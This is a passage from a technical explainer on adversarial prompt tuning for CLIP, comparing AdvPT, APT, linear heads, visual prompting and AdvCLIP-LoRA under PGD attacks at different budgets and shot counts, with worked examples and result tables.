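D measures how far apart the two image vectors are. Zhang and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which usually compares two probability distributions. At the clean image, D and its gradient are both zero, so this kind of attack has to start from a slightly shifted image. V appears only in the second formula, through the prompts t_k. The attacked vectors e_i are already constants when the optimiser starts changing the prompt.

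Zhang and colleagues built the bank with ten PGD steps at a budget of 8/255 and learned 32 context vectors. They trained for 100 epochs in batches of 32 on most datasets, and for 5 epochs in batches of 512 on ImageNet. The larger batches are feasible because the bank holds only 512 numbers per image in a ViT-B model.

The design mainly saves computation. *NAP-Tuning* (2025), which introduces the successor to AdvPT, says that AdvPT focused on avoiding backpropagation through the model's backbone. The design also fits the attacker Zhang and colleagues assume, who knows the weights of both encoders but does not know that the prompt has been tuned. Such an attacker can still push an image away from its clean vector, as the attack used to build the bank does. An attacker who knows the learned prompt can target it directly, and AdvPT's training does not prepare the context vectors for that. AdvPT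 also uses the ordinary CLIP image encoder, whereas APT starts from one that TeCoA has made robust.

### APT: attack again after every update

APT, by Li and colleagues, keeps CoOp's prompt, its loss and most of its recipe, but adds an attack to the training loop between building the prompts and updating them. A single iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of 32 labelled images.
2. Put the current context vectors in front of each class name and compute the prompts' vectors with the text encoder.
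3. Attack the 32 images with three steps of PGD, using those same prompt vectors.
4. Pass the attacked images through the image encoder and compute the cross-entropy with the correct labels.
5. Backpropagate this loss through the text encoder to the context vectors and update them.
6. Discard the attacked images and go on to the next batch, with the new context vectors.

As in CoOp, only the context vectors change from one iteration to the next. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, describe APT as adversarial training applied to the prompt, which in a single formula is

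$$\min_{V}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(x+\delta,\,t(V),\,y\big)\right]$$

This is Mądry and colleagues' formula with the context vectors V in place of the network's weights θ. Unlike in AdvPT, V also appears inside the inner maximum, so the worst perturbation for an image depends on the prompt.

In step 3, the attacker backpropagates through the image encoder to the pixels and changes them to raise the loss. In step 5, the optimiser backpropagates through the text encoder to the context vectors and updates them to lower the loss. CoOp backpropagates only through the text encoder, so backpropagation through the image encoder accounts for most of the computation that APT adds.

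Li and colleagues keep CoOp's default of 16 context vectors, its learning rate and its number of epochs, and train for 200 epochs on a full training set. On ImageNet, they train for 50 epochs with 16 shots and for 20 epochs otherwise. They report results for the final prompt rather than the best one found during training.

The pseudocode in the APT paper swaps the minimum and maximum in the lines that keep values within bounds, so code that follows it exactly would turn every image black.

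### Where the budget enters

The budget ε appears in three places in the attack. It limits the total change to each pixel value, it sets the range of the random starting point, and it fixes the size of each step. In brightness levels out of 255, the numbers are:

| | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a pixel value | 1 | 4 |
| Random start, anywhere between | −1 and 1 | −4 and 4 |
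| Size of each of the 3 training steps (2ε/3) | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Size of each of the 100 test steps (ε/4) | 0.25 | 1 |

Because the step size grows in proportion to ε, the attack makes the same number of moves across the permitted range at either budget.

The perturbation budget ε affects the context vectors only through the images that the attack produces, and it is fixed once training ends. Training at ε = 1/255 includes no changes as large as 4/255, so a user who wants protection at the larger budget has to train again.

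### One iteration in numbers

This example uses the same cat photograph and three classes, with τ still at 0.01 and a budget of 4/255. The photograph's loss is about 0.05 before the attack. The numbers are again invented, but realistic in size.

In APT training, the pixel from the earlier PGD example, whose original value is 100, again starts at a random value of 101.5 but changes in larger steps.

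1. The gradient is positive, so PGD adds 2.67. The result of 104.17 is out of bounds, and PGD pulls it back to 104.
2. All the other pixels have changed too, and the gradient for this one is now negative. PGD subtracts 2.67, which gives 101.33.
3. The gradient is positive again, and the value returns to 104.

PGD makes the same three moves for all 150,528 values at once. Suppose the attacked image then has similarities of 0.250 with cat, 0.255 with dog and 0.205 with car. Dividing by τ and applying the softmax gives 37.6% for cat, 62.0% for dog and 0.4% for car. The model's answer is now "dog", and the loss has risen to 0.98.

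The next step is to update the context vectors as in CoOp. The first factor of the gradient, (p_j − 𝟙[j = y])/τ, is −62.4 for cat, 62.0 for dog and 0.4 for car, compared with −4.8, 4.7 and 0.1 on the clean photograph. CLIP already classified the clean photograph well, so training on it would hardly have changed the prompt. The attacked image has a much stronger effect because the factor is about 13 times as large for cat and dog.

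Now take a single number in a single context vector. Suppose that raising it slightly would raise the similarity with cat at a rate of 0.03, with dog at 0.01 and with car at 0.02. Its gradient is then

$$(-62.4)(0.03)+(62.0)(0.01)+(0.4)(0.02)\approx-1.24$$

At a learning rate of 0.002, the optimiser raises the number by about 0.0025, compared with a standard deviation of 0.02 for CoOp's starting values. In practice, the gradient is averaged over the batch's 32 images, and the optimiser updates each of the 8,192 numbers in a 16-vector unified context by the same rule.

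The three factors add up to zero, as they always do in a softmax, so a change to the context that raised all three similarities equally would not change the loss. The change in the example helps because it raises the similarity with "cat" more than the similarity with "dog". A shared context can therefore improve robustness only by changing the similarities for different class names by different amounts.

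The next iteration starts from the new context, and the attacker also gets the new prompt vectors. If the update moved the cat prompt out of the direction in which PGD had just pushed the photograph, PGD will push the photograph in a different direction the next time it is used.

### Three ways of making the training attacks

Li and colleagues compared three options, including attacking with the current prompt. The simplest alternative is to attack with a fixed prompt, "a photo of a [CLASS]", throughout training. Because the image encoder is frozen and the attack prompt never changes, one attack per image is enough, and the attacked images' vectors can be stored, as in AdvPT.

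The most elaborate alternative perturbs the prompt along with the image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\;\delta'}L(x+\delta,\,t+\delta',\,y)$$

The second perturbation δ′ shifts the prompt's word embeddings and context vectors to raise the loss. It starts at zero and moves by the gradient times a step size α′ in each PGD step, with no limit on its total size. Perturbing the prompt is meant to produce stronger attacked images. The perturbed prompt is discarded after the attack, and the update in step 5 uses the unperturbed one.

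Li and colleagues trained prompts with each method at 16 shots, with 16 context vectors and a budget of 4/255. They tested every learned prompt with attacks aimed at that prompt. The table gives averages over the 11 datasets for the unified context (UC) and the class-specific context (CSC).

| Prompt in the training attack | UC: clean | UC: robustness | CSC: clean | CSC: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
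| Fixed, "a photo of a" | 44.42 | 12.30 | 43.52 | 11.13 |
| Current | 51.06 | 20.19 | 54.21 | 20.68 |
| Current, perturbed with α′ = 0.1 | 53.31 | 17.99 | 55.10 | 19.42 |
| Current, perturbed with α′ = 0.01 | 52.01 | 19.99 | 54.25 | 20.66 |
| Current, perturbed with α′ = 0.001 | 51.60 | 20.25 | 54.24 | 20.69 |

Hand-written prompts scored 33.0% clean accuracy and 10.3% robustness with the same encoder and budget. Compared with them, training on attacks generated against a fixed prompt added about 2 points of robustness, while training on attacks generated against the prompt as it was being learned added about 10.

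Perturbing the prompt as well barely improved robustness. The best robustness under UC was 20.25%, only 0.06 points higher than without the perturbation, and at that setting the prompt hardly changes. With α′ = 0.1, clean accuracy rose by 2.25 points and robustness fell by 2.20. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the distance between the perturbed prompt and the original. This agrees with their six-prompt experiment, in which attacks were weaker when the two prompts differed. They chose the current prompt without perturbation as the default because it requires less computation.

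### Why a fixed attack goes stale

Adversarial training needs new perturbations because the model changes. Prompt tuning needs them too, even though both encoders are frozen and an attacked image keeps the same vector. The prompts' vectors are the weights of CLIP's classifier, so changing the prompts changes the classifier, and a perturbation made against the old one may not work against the new one.

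A two-dimensional toy example shows how this misdirects training. Suppose there are two classes, and let d be a unit vector pointing from the wrong class to the right one. The model classifies an image f correctly if the margin, d · f, is positive. The clean image is f = (0.5, 0.5), and an attacker may move it by a distance of 0.6. The worst move is directly against d, which lowers the margin by 0.6.

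The hand-written prompt has d = (1, 0). The attacker moves the image to (−0.1, 0.5), where the margin is −0.1 and the answer is wrong. Now store this attacked image and train a new direction on it alone. The best fit points straight at the stored image:

| Direction d | Margin on the clean image | Margin on the stored attack | Margin under a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written: (1, 0) | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
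| Fitted to the stored attack: (−0.20, 0.98) | 0.39 | 0.51 | −0.21 |
| Fitted with fresh attacks: (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The second direction appears to succeed completely on the stored image, but it does worse than the hand-written prompt on the clean image and under a fresh attack, because training has only moved the weak spot out of the old attack's reach. The third direction does worse on the stored image but is the only one that withstands a new attack. Real image vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and the budget applies to pixels rather than vectors, but the mechanism is the same.

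Li and colleagues' measurements fit this account. In one test, an APT prompt with a unified context, trained on all the data, had 24.76% robustness against attacks aimed at the learned prompt and 35.30% against attacks aimed at the hand-written prompt "a photo of a". Testing only with attacks on the hand-written prompt would thus overstate the learned prompt's robustness by more than 10 points.

Training on fixed attacks gave slightly lower robustness than training on no attacks at all, and much lower clean accuracy. Li and colleagues used CoOp to train a unified context on clean images, with the same encoder and number of shots. Averaged across datasets, APT was 6.9 points more robust than this prompt and 3.8 points less accurate on clean images, which puts the clean-trained prompt at about 13.3% robustness and 54.9% clean accuracy. The prompt trained on fixed attacks scored 12.30% and 44.42%.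 The toy example is consistent with this result, since a direction fitted to the clean image would also be (0.71, 0.71).

The same objection applies to AdvPT's bank. According to *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025), the key difference between the methods is that APT updates its attacks at each iteration, while AdvPT generates them in advance.

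Li and colleagues did not test AdvPT, however, and their experiment with the fixed prompt differs from it. AdvPT's attack pushes an image away from its own clean vector rather than from the words "a photo of a", and it uses a larger budget. AdvPT's image encoder is also not a robust one. Their comparison does show that an unchanged encoder, the usual reason for storing attacks, is not enough to keep them useful.

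### What the training costs

Storing the attacks takes much less computation. The table shows the number of passes through the two encoders for one batch, with the three attack steps that APT uses. Following the analysis by Li and colleagues, it includes one forward and one backward pass through the image encoder for every attack step. The update needs one forward pass through each encoder and one backward pass through the text encoder, but it doesn't need the image encoder if the attacked vectors are already stored.

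| Method | Image encoder, forward | Image encoder, backward | Text encoder, forward | Text encoder, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp, clean images | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stored attacks, after the store is full | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| APT, current prompt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| APT, prompt also perturbed | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

At 16 shots, APT trains for 200 epochs, which takes 800 forward and 600 backward passes through the image encoder per training image. A bank built with ten PGD steps takes about 12 forward and 10 backward passes per image, however long training lasts.

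Zhang and colleagues compared AdvPT with adversarial training on a dataset of cats and dogs, using ten PGD steps in both. Adversarial training took at least ten times as long as AdvPT, including the time AdvPT needed to build the bank. They also report an advantage of more than 100 times, but that figure appears to be the speedup multiplied by AdvPT's greater gain in accuracy under attack. A faster form of adversarial training was still slower than AdvPT, but by a smaller margin.

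In 2026, Chen and colleagues measured the computing resources needed to train APT, as a baseline for their own method. They trained on 16 examples per class from half of each dataset's classes, using a ViT-B/32 encoder, a perturbation budget of 4/255 and a single Quadro RTX 8000 graphics card.

| Dataset | Classes in training | Training time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 500 | 5.83 hours | 11.5 GB |
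| DTD (textures) | 24 | 0.21 hours | 2.4 GB |

ImageNet has more images, and each batch also takes longer. With batches of 32 and the usual number of epochs, this works out to roughly 1.7 seconds per batch on ImageNet and 0.3 on DTD. Since the batches are the same size, most of the difference probably comes from the text encoder, which has to process 500 prompts instead of 24 and keep the intermediate results for backpropagation. On datasets with many classes, the text encoder can therefore take longer than the attack, and storing the attacked vectors would save a smaller share of the time than the number of passes suggests.

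A larger image encoder also increases training time and memory use. With a ViT-L/14, training on DTD took 0.95 hours and 9.2 GB. Later methods with more learnable parts are slower than APT. On ImageNet, FAP, which also learns vectors inside the image encoder, took 11.22 hours, and Chen and colleagues' own method took 9.65 hours.

This computation is needed only during training. Once trained, APT took a measured 1.70 milliseconds to classify an image. But the training times do not include training the robust image encoder that APT starts from, and anyone who cannot download a suitable encoder has to train one first.

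## What do the attack budget and the number of labelled images change?

With 16 labelled images per class and an attack budget of 4/255, APT made CLIP about 10 points more robust than hand-written prompts did. Li and colleagues also ran APT at a budget of 1/255, and with 1 image per class, 4 images per class, and the whole training set (100 images per class on ImageNet). More images helped at both budgets, but one image per class was enough to help considerably only at 1/255.

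### APT and three alternatives

The experiment uses the same 11 datasets as CoOp and a frozen ViT-B/32 image encoder that TeCoA has made robust. APT learns a unified context of 16 vectors. Li and colleagues compared it with hand-written prompts, which need no training, and with two other ways of adapting the same encoder.

Adversarial visual prompting keeps the hand-written prompts and learns a frame of pixel values to add around the edge of every image. The linear head replaces the text encoder with a single layer that turns the image's vector directly into one score per class, and PGD attacks the head's predictions during training. All methods that needed training used the same images. Each cell gives the average clean accuracy, then the average robustness.

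| Budget | Training images | Hand-written prompts | Visual prompting | Linear head | APT, unified context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 shot | 45.2 / 32.1 | 44.6 / 31.6 | 30.6 / 21.7 | 51.3 / 35.1 |
| 1/255 | 4 shots | 45.2 / 32.1 | 45.0 / 32.4 | 46.9 / 34.4 | 58.2 / 40.8 |
| 1/255 | 16 shots | 45.2 / 32.1 | 45.7 / 33.6 | 66.4 / 51.0 | 66.5 / 49.0 |
| 1/255 | All data | 45.2 / 32.1 | 50.6 / 39.0 | 71.1 / 56.9 | 70.9 / 54.3 |
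| 4/255 | 1 shot | 33.0 / 10.3 | 32.2 / 10.5 | 19.2 / 8.5 | 33.1 / 11.4 |
| 4/255 | 4 shots | 33.0 / 10.3 | 32.4 / 10.8 | 32.4 / 13.9 | 41.8 / 15.2 |
| 4/255 | 16 shots | 33.0 / 10.3 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 51.5 / 22.9 | 51.1 / 20.2 |
| 4/255 | All data | 33.0 / 10.3 | 34.4 / 13.1 | 54.9 / 27.5 | 54.9 / 24.8 |

At an attack budget of 1/255, tuning on one labelled image per class raises clean accuracy by 6.1 points and robustness by 3.0 points over hand-written prompts. At 4/255, one image per class raises clean accuracy by 0.1 points and robustness by 1.1. Four images per class are enough for a clear gain at either budget.

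Clean accuracy levels off sooner than robustness as the number of labelled images grows. At an attack budget of 4/255, training on 16 labelled images per class raises clean accuracy by 18.1 points, compared with 21.9 for the full training sets. Robustness rises by 9.9 points, compared with 14.5. Someone who cares mainly about accuracy on attacked images therefore has more reason to label beyond 16 images per class.

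Except on ImageNet, APT trains for four times as many epochs with 16 shots as with one. Each epoch also has 16 times as many images, so the 16-shot prompt gets 64 times as much training. Li and colleagues did not train a one-shot prompt for longer, so their results don't separate the benefit of new images from the benefit of more updates.

### How much of the gain is ordinary accuracy?

An image that CLIP gets wrong before the attack will almost always stay wrong after it. A prompt can therefore raise robustness by helping CLIP get more clean images right or by making its right answers harder to overturn. Dividing robustness by clean accuracy gives a rough measure of the second effect, because it estimates the share of correct answers that survive the attack.

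| Budget | Hand-written | APT, 1 shot | APT, 4 shots | APT, 16 shots | APT, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 71% | 68% | 70% | 74% | 77% |
| 4/255 | 31% | 34% | 36% | 40% | 45% |

At 1/255, the share of clean accuracy that remains under attack barely changes. Had it stayed at 71%, the higher clean accuracy alone would have raised robustness with all data from 32.1% to about 50.4%, or 18 of the 22 points gained. Most of APT's benefit at this budget seems to come, like CoOp's, from a prompt that suits the dataset better, with the robust encoder providing the resistance to attack.

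At 4/255, by the same calculation, about 7 of the 14.5 points come from clean accuracy. The other half comes from answers that have become harder for an attack to change. These figures rely on ratios of averages over 11 very different datasets, so they show only rough proportions, but they suggest that training on attacked images matters more at the larger budget.

### Each budget has its own encoder

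Hand-written prompts score 45.2% on clean images in the upper half of the main table and 33.0% in the lower half. The prompts are the same and clean accuracy involves no attack, so the two halves must use different image encoders. Li and colleagues do not say this, but they evidently used one TeCoA encoder trained at 1/255 and another trained at 4/255.

Chen and colleagues follow the same protocol, and their results are consistent with this reading. They tested hand-written prompts on half of each dataset's classes and measured an average clean accuracy of 54.4% in their 1/255 experiments and 44.5% in their 4/255 experiments. For the ImageNet classes in this test, clean accuracy was 58.9% and 43.7%, respectively.

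Changing the budget changes the attacks used to harden the encoder, train the prompt and test the model. With 16 shots, APT's robustness is 49.0% at 1/255 and 20.2% at 4/255. This difference of almost 29 points therefore doesn't measure how much robustness a given model loses when the attacker's budget grows. Comparisons within a budget are sound because all the methods share the same encoder.

Prompt tuning also does not recover the clean accuracy lost to stronger hardening. The gap between the two encoders is 12.2 points with hand-written prompts and 16.0 points with APT prompts trained on all the data. Part of the wider gap may come from the prompts themselves, since those for the more strongly hardened encoder were also trained on stronger attacks.

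The different encoders may also explain why one shot helps so little at 4/255. Stronger hardening leaves less information in the image vectors for telling classes apart, and the training attack pushes the vector of each class's only image further from the correct class. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation or offer another.

Separating the three changes would require a crossed test, in which a prompt trained at one budget is attacked at another. Neither Li and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report one. The nearest evidence comes from encoders without learned prompts. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked their TeCoA encoders at 4/255, the one trained at 2/255 was on average about 5 points less robust outside ImageNet than the one trained at 4/255. The encoder trained at too small a budget lost some robustness but did not collapse. It is unclear whether a learned prompt would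 behave the same way.

### The linear head and the pixel frame

With one labelled image per class, the linear head does much worse than hand-written prompts at both budgets. It has to learn each class from a single attacked image, whereas APT starts with the class names. For the same reason, the linear probe did worse than CoOp when there were few clean training images.

By 16 shots, APT no longer has this advantage. At 4/255, the head is 0.4 points more accurate than APT and 2.7 points more robust. At 1/255, the two have the same clean accuracy, and the head is 2.0 points more robust. The pattern is the same with the full training sets.

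Li and colleagues conclude that with 16 or more shots, APT is about as robust as the head and considerably more accurate. This is true only of the version with a separate context for each class. The unified context in the table is less robust than the head and no more accurate.

The head has more weights to train than the unified context. It needs at least 512 per class, or 51,200 for a dataset with 100 classes, while the unified context has 8,192 in total. Like any fixed output layer, the head also cannot predict classes it was not trained on.

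The head's strong results do not hold everywhere either. On ImageNet with 16 shots and a budget of 4/255, the head reached only 31.9% clean accuracy, against 40.8% for an APT prompt with four context vectors, though the head's robustness was slightly higher (12.9% against 12.3%). Li and colleagues found that the head still underfitted ImageNet with 100 shots, failing to fit even its training images well, and that training for 50 epochs instead of 20 did not help.

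With a ResNet-50 image encoder, 16 shots and a budget of 1/255, the unified prompt also comes out better overall:

| Method, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 37.4 | 22.4 |
| Visual prompting | 37.6 | 25.0 |
| Linear head | 50.1 | 39.1 |
| APT, unified context | 58.4 | 38.3 |

Here APT is 0.8 points less robust than the linear head but 8.2 points more accurate on clean images. So when data is plentiful, the better choice between a prompt and a linear head depends on the encoder.

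Visual prompting barely improves on hand-written prompts until it has all the data, and even then it scores below a four-shot APT prompt at both budgets. The comparison may be unfair to visual prompting because, as Li and colleagues describe the training, the attacks it learns from target the model without the pixel frame. In their own experiments with text prompts, training on attacks that ignored the learned prompt worked poorly.

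Li and colleagues also tried learning a separate frame for each class, the version that had worked best on CIFAR-10, and found that it generalised poorly with CLIP. Adding a frame on top of a finished APT prompt, trained on all the data at 4/255, raised robustness from 24.8% to 25.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 54.9% to 54.2%. They take this as a sign that the two methods complement each other, but the gain is small.

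### The price in clean accuracy

APT beats hand-written prompts on both clean and adversarial images, but it is less accurate on clean images than CoOp prompts, which were trained on clean images. Li and colleagues show this in a dataset-by-dataset comparison at 16 shots and an attack budget of 4/255.

The last column of the table below is a way of weighing the two changes against each other. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of the images that reach the model. Its overall accuracy is then

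$$(1-q)\,A+q\,R$$

where A is clean accuracy and R is robustness. If APT lowers A by a and raises R by r, it improves overall accuracy when

$$q>\frac{a}{a+r}$$

| Dataset | Gain in robustness | Loss in clean accuracy | Attacked share at which APT breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 16% |
| Flowers102 | 11.2 | 2.3 | 17% |
| EuroSAT | 16.8 | 4.4 | 21% |
| DTD | 5.1 | 2.0 | 28% |
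| OxfordPets | 7.9 | 3.1 | 28% |
| UCF101 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 36% |
| ImageNet | 3.5 | 2.3 | 40% |
| SUN397 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 45% |
| Food101 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 57% |
| FGVCAircraft | 3.9 | 5.2 | 57% |
| StanfordCars | 4.9 | 7.9 | 62% |
| Average | 6.9 | 3.8 | 36% |

Li and colleagues call the trade-off attractive because robustness rises by more than accuracy falls on most datasets, which is true of 8 of the 11. But APT gives more right answers than the prompt trained on clean images only if enough images are attacked, about one in six on Flowers102 and more than three in five on StanfordCars. Few systems face attacks on a third of their inputs, so the prompt trained on clean images is usually more accurate in ordinary use. APT makes sense where a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

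The three datasets with the worst trade-offs, Food101, FGVCAircraft and StanfordCars, require the model to distinguish dishes, aircraft models and car models. With hand-written prompts, Chen and colleagues measured robustness of 3.3, 0.4 and 1.0% on them at 4/255. The encoder hardly separates these classes under attack, so changing the prompt can do little to improve robustness.

Only about 24% of the correct answers from the prompts trained on clean images survive the attack, compared with 31% for the hand-written prompts.

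Both kinds of learned prompt use the hardened encoder, so comparing them does not show the larger loss of clean accuracy that comes from hardening. Mrabah and colleagues' undefended ViT-B/16 CLIP averaged 64.1% on the same 11 datasets before any training, while APT at 4/255 reaches 54.9% with every available label. Some of this difference arises because the ViT-B/16 processes images in finer patches than the ViT-B/32, but a user who adopts the 4/255 encoder should still expect to lose clean accuracy that APT does not fully restore.

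### Why ImageNet gains little

On ImageNet, APT with 16 shots at 4/255 improves on the hand-written prompt by only 1.1 points in clean accuracy and 1.9 in robustness. Li and colleagues attribute this to TeCoA having already trained the encoder on the whole ImageNet training set with the hand-written prompts as targets, which adapted the encoder's weights to the words "a photo of a". Replacing those words moves the prompt vectors away from where the encoder learned to put attacked images, and APT has 16,000 images to compensate for training on 1.28 million.

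In few-shot tests by Chen and colleagues, the hand-written prompt scored 40.1% on clean ImageNet images, while APT scored 37.9% with one labelled image per class, 39.1% with four and 41.1% with 16. APT therefore needed more than four images per class to match the hand-written prompt.

Training the prompt on clean images also raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness. The differences that Li and colleagues report imply that the CoOp-style prompt reached about 43% clean accuracy and just under 9% robustness on ImageNet, compared with 39.9% and 10.3% for the hand-written prompt. Fitting the prompt to clean images moved it away from the wording used to train the encoder for robustness.

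The encoder's earlier training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With ordinary CLIP and no attacks, CoOp gained 4.77 points on ImageNet, far below its average of about 15. ImageNet's classes are common objects that CLIP already recognises by name, and a single context has to work for a thousand of them. A cleaner test would make the encoder robust without using ImageNet's prompts, as Schlarmann and colleagues' label-free method does. Chen and colleagues tested APT on such an encoder, but not on ImageNet.

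### The 2026 reruns

Chen and colleagues retrained APT with 1, 4 and 16 shots at 4/255, as a baseline for a method of their own called ADAPT. They summarise each result by the harmonic mean of clean accuracy A and robustness R:

$$H=\frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

The harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of the two numbers, which here is robustness, so a method can't get a high score from clean accuracy alone. Applying the formula to the 2024 averages allows a direct comparison.

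| Method | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT, results of Li and colleagues | 17.0 | 22.3 | 29.0 |
| APT, rerun by Chen and colleagues | 17.4 | 21.9 | 29.0 |
| FAP | 19.6 | 22.8 | 28.4 |
| ADAPT | 19.0 | 23.4 | 29.5 |
| ADAPT with learned vectors in both encoders | 20.0 | 24.8 | 30.1 |

Two research groups, two years apart, obtained APT scores within half a point of each other. This agreement is reassuring because, with one or four shots, the choice of training images could easily have changed the scores substantially. The two results are not fully independent, however, since Chen and colleagues built on APT's published code.

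The rerun also confirms that one-shot APT does little at this budget. Hand-written prompts scored 33.7% clean accuracy and 10.8% robustness. One-shot APT raised robustness by about a point, to about 11.8%, and lowered clean accuracy by half a point, to 33.2%.

This average includes some losses. On OxfordPets, one-shot APT lowered clean accuracy from 66.3% to 59.6% and left robustness unchanged at about 15.5%. With 16 shots, its harmonic mean there rose to 30.8, from 25.2 for hand-written prompts. On Flowers102, the harmonic mean more than tripled over the same range, from 13.8 to 50.3.

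Later methods improve on APT most when labelled images are scarce. ADAPT leads APT by 1.6 points with one shot and by 0.5 with 16. Over the same range, FAP goes from about 2 points ahead of APT to slightly behind it. ADAPT keeps the learned prompt close to a hand-written one, which probably helps when a single image represents its class poorly. With 16 shots, APT is still competitive on the classes it was trained on.

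### Low-rank adaptation as a rival

Few-shot training can also change the encoders themselves without retraining all their weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

If W₀ has 512 rows and 512 columns, it holds 262,144 numbers. At rank 2, B has two columns and A has two rows, so together they hold 2,048 numbers. B starts at zero, so training begins with the original model.

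Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, combine LoRA with adversarial training and call the result AdvCLIP-LoRA. They add rank-2 matrices to both of CLIP's encoders and solve

$$\min_{A,B}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;f(W_0+BA,\;\delta)$$

where f is the loss and Δ is the set of permitted perturbations. Each iteration has two parts.

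1. Update the perturbation δ by gradient ascent, and pull it back into the permitted set. The number of these updates, τ, ranges from 1 to 10 in the experiments.
2. Add δ to the images, and update A and B by gradient descent.

The algorithm as written updates a single perturbation using the gradient averaged over the batch and carries it over to the next iteration, whereas APT computes a new perturbation for each image.

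The table gives averages over eight datasets with a ViT-B/16, calculated from the per-dataset results. Each cell again shows clean accuracy followed by robustness, here against 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 2.

| Method | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on clean images | 78.1 / 8.3 | 81.2 / 8.9 | 85.0 / 10.0 |
| AdvCLIP-LoRA, τ = 1 | 70.9 / 13.3 | 79.3 / 35.5 | 84.5 / 39.0 |
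| AdvCLIP-LoRA, τ = 6 | 63.2 / 20.1 | 79.6 / 59.8 | 83.8 / 67.0 |

The number of shots matters here even more than for APT. With one image per class and τ = 6, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 15 points and raises robustness by 12. With 16 images per class, it lowers clean accuracy by about 1 point and raises robustness by 57.

The method also appears to start from ordinary CLIP, because it can change the image encoder during training. It therefore avoids the loss of clean accuracy that comes with a TeCoA encoder. Ghiasvand and colleagues point out that APT and FAP sometimes classify clean images worse than CLIP does without further training.

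These figures are far higher than APT's, but they come from a different and easier test. Ghiasvand and colleagues train with a budget of 10 and run PGD with a budget of 2, presumably in brightness levels out of 255. Training and test budgets rarely differ, and here the difference favours the defence. When they raised the test budget on ImageNet, robustness fell. Their eight datasets leave out EuroSAT, StanfordCars and FGVCAircraft. On the last two, the TeCoA encoder's robustness at 4/255 is close to zero.

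The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single gradient step. With 16 shots and τ = 10, AdvCLIP-LoRA scored 54.7% on ImageNet against FGSM with a budget of 10, and 57.6% against PGD with a budget of 2. The single-step attack was only slightly more damaging despite having five times the budget, so the budget is a poor measure of an attack's strength unless the number of steps is also known.

The undefended model's scores are another reason for caution, because they indicate that the PGD attack on AdvCLIP-LoRA is probably weak. LoRA trained on clean images still classifies 10% of the attacked images correctly on average, and 31% on Caltech101. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced an undefended CLIP's accuracy to 0.0% at 2/255. Their model was larger and their attacks ran for longer, but an effective attack at this budget should still bring an undefended model's accuracy close to zero. A stronger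 attack could lower the 67% considerably.

Ghiasvand and colleagues also prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes to A and B no longer reduce the worst-case loss. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, which means that every model has exactly one worst perturbation and gradient ascent finds it. Neural network losses do not generally have this property.

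Ghiasvand and colleagues compared AdvCLIP-LoRA directly with APT using scores from the 2025 paper on evolution-based region adversarial prompt learning. They did not retrain or attack APT themselves. AdvCLIP-LoRA has clearly higher clean accuracy, but no one has yet measured both methods under the same attack, at the same budget and with the same image encoder.

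## Should all classes share one context, or should each have its own?

Like CoOp, APT can learn either a unified context, which all classes share, or a class-specific context, with separate vectors for each class. When Li and colleagues trained both on attacked images, the class-specific context did better than the unified one if labelled images were plentiful, but worse if they were scarce. With one image per class, it did worse than hand-written prompts.

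### How much each design has to learn

With 16 vectors, a unified context has 8,192 learned numbers in total, and a class-specific context has 8,192 for every class. The last two columns show each total divided by the number of training images, at 1 shot and 16 shots respectively.

| Dataset | Classes | Unified: learned numbers | Class-specific: learned numbers | Unified: per image | Class-specific: per image |
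|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 10 | 8,192 | 81,920 | 819 / 51 | 8,192 / 512 |
| Flowers102 | 102 | 8,192 | 835,584 | 80 / 5 | 8,192 / 512 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 8,192 | 8,192,000 | 8 / 0.5 | 8,192 / 512 |

Extra classes help when all classes share one context, because they provide more images for training the same 8,192 parameters. This benefit is lost when each class has its own context, since every new class also adds its own vectors to train.

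The table makes the class-specific design look worse than it is, because each class's context also learns from images of other classes. For each image, the gradient has one factor per class, and these factors add up to zero. The factors for the wrong classes therefore have the same total size as the factor for the right class. Measured by these factors, class-specific contexts get, on average, half of their training signal from images of other classes.

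Attacks strengthen that signal. In the earlier cat example, the factor for "dog" was 4.7 before the attack and 62.0 after it, so the context for "dog" would learn far more from the attacked photograph. But a cat photograph can only help that context learn which images it should not match. It has to learn what dogs look like from the few images of dogs.

### The crossover

Li and colleagues compared the two designs on the usual 11 datasets, using robust ViT-B/32 encoders and 16 context vectors. Each cell shows average clean accuracy, then average robustness.

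| Budget | Training images | Unified | Class-specific | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 shot | 51.3 / 35.1 | 39.9 / 26.2 | −11.4 / −8.9 |
| 1/255 | 4 shots | 58.2 / 40.8 | 54.3 / 37.8 | −3.9 / −3.0 |
| 1/255 | 16 shots | 66.5 / 49.0 | 66.6 / 49.1 | +0.1 / +0.1 |
| 1/255 | All data | 70.9 / 54.3 | 73.5 / 57.1 | +2.6 / +2.8 |
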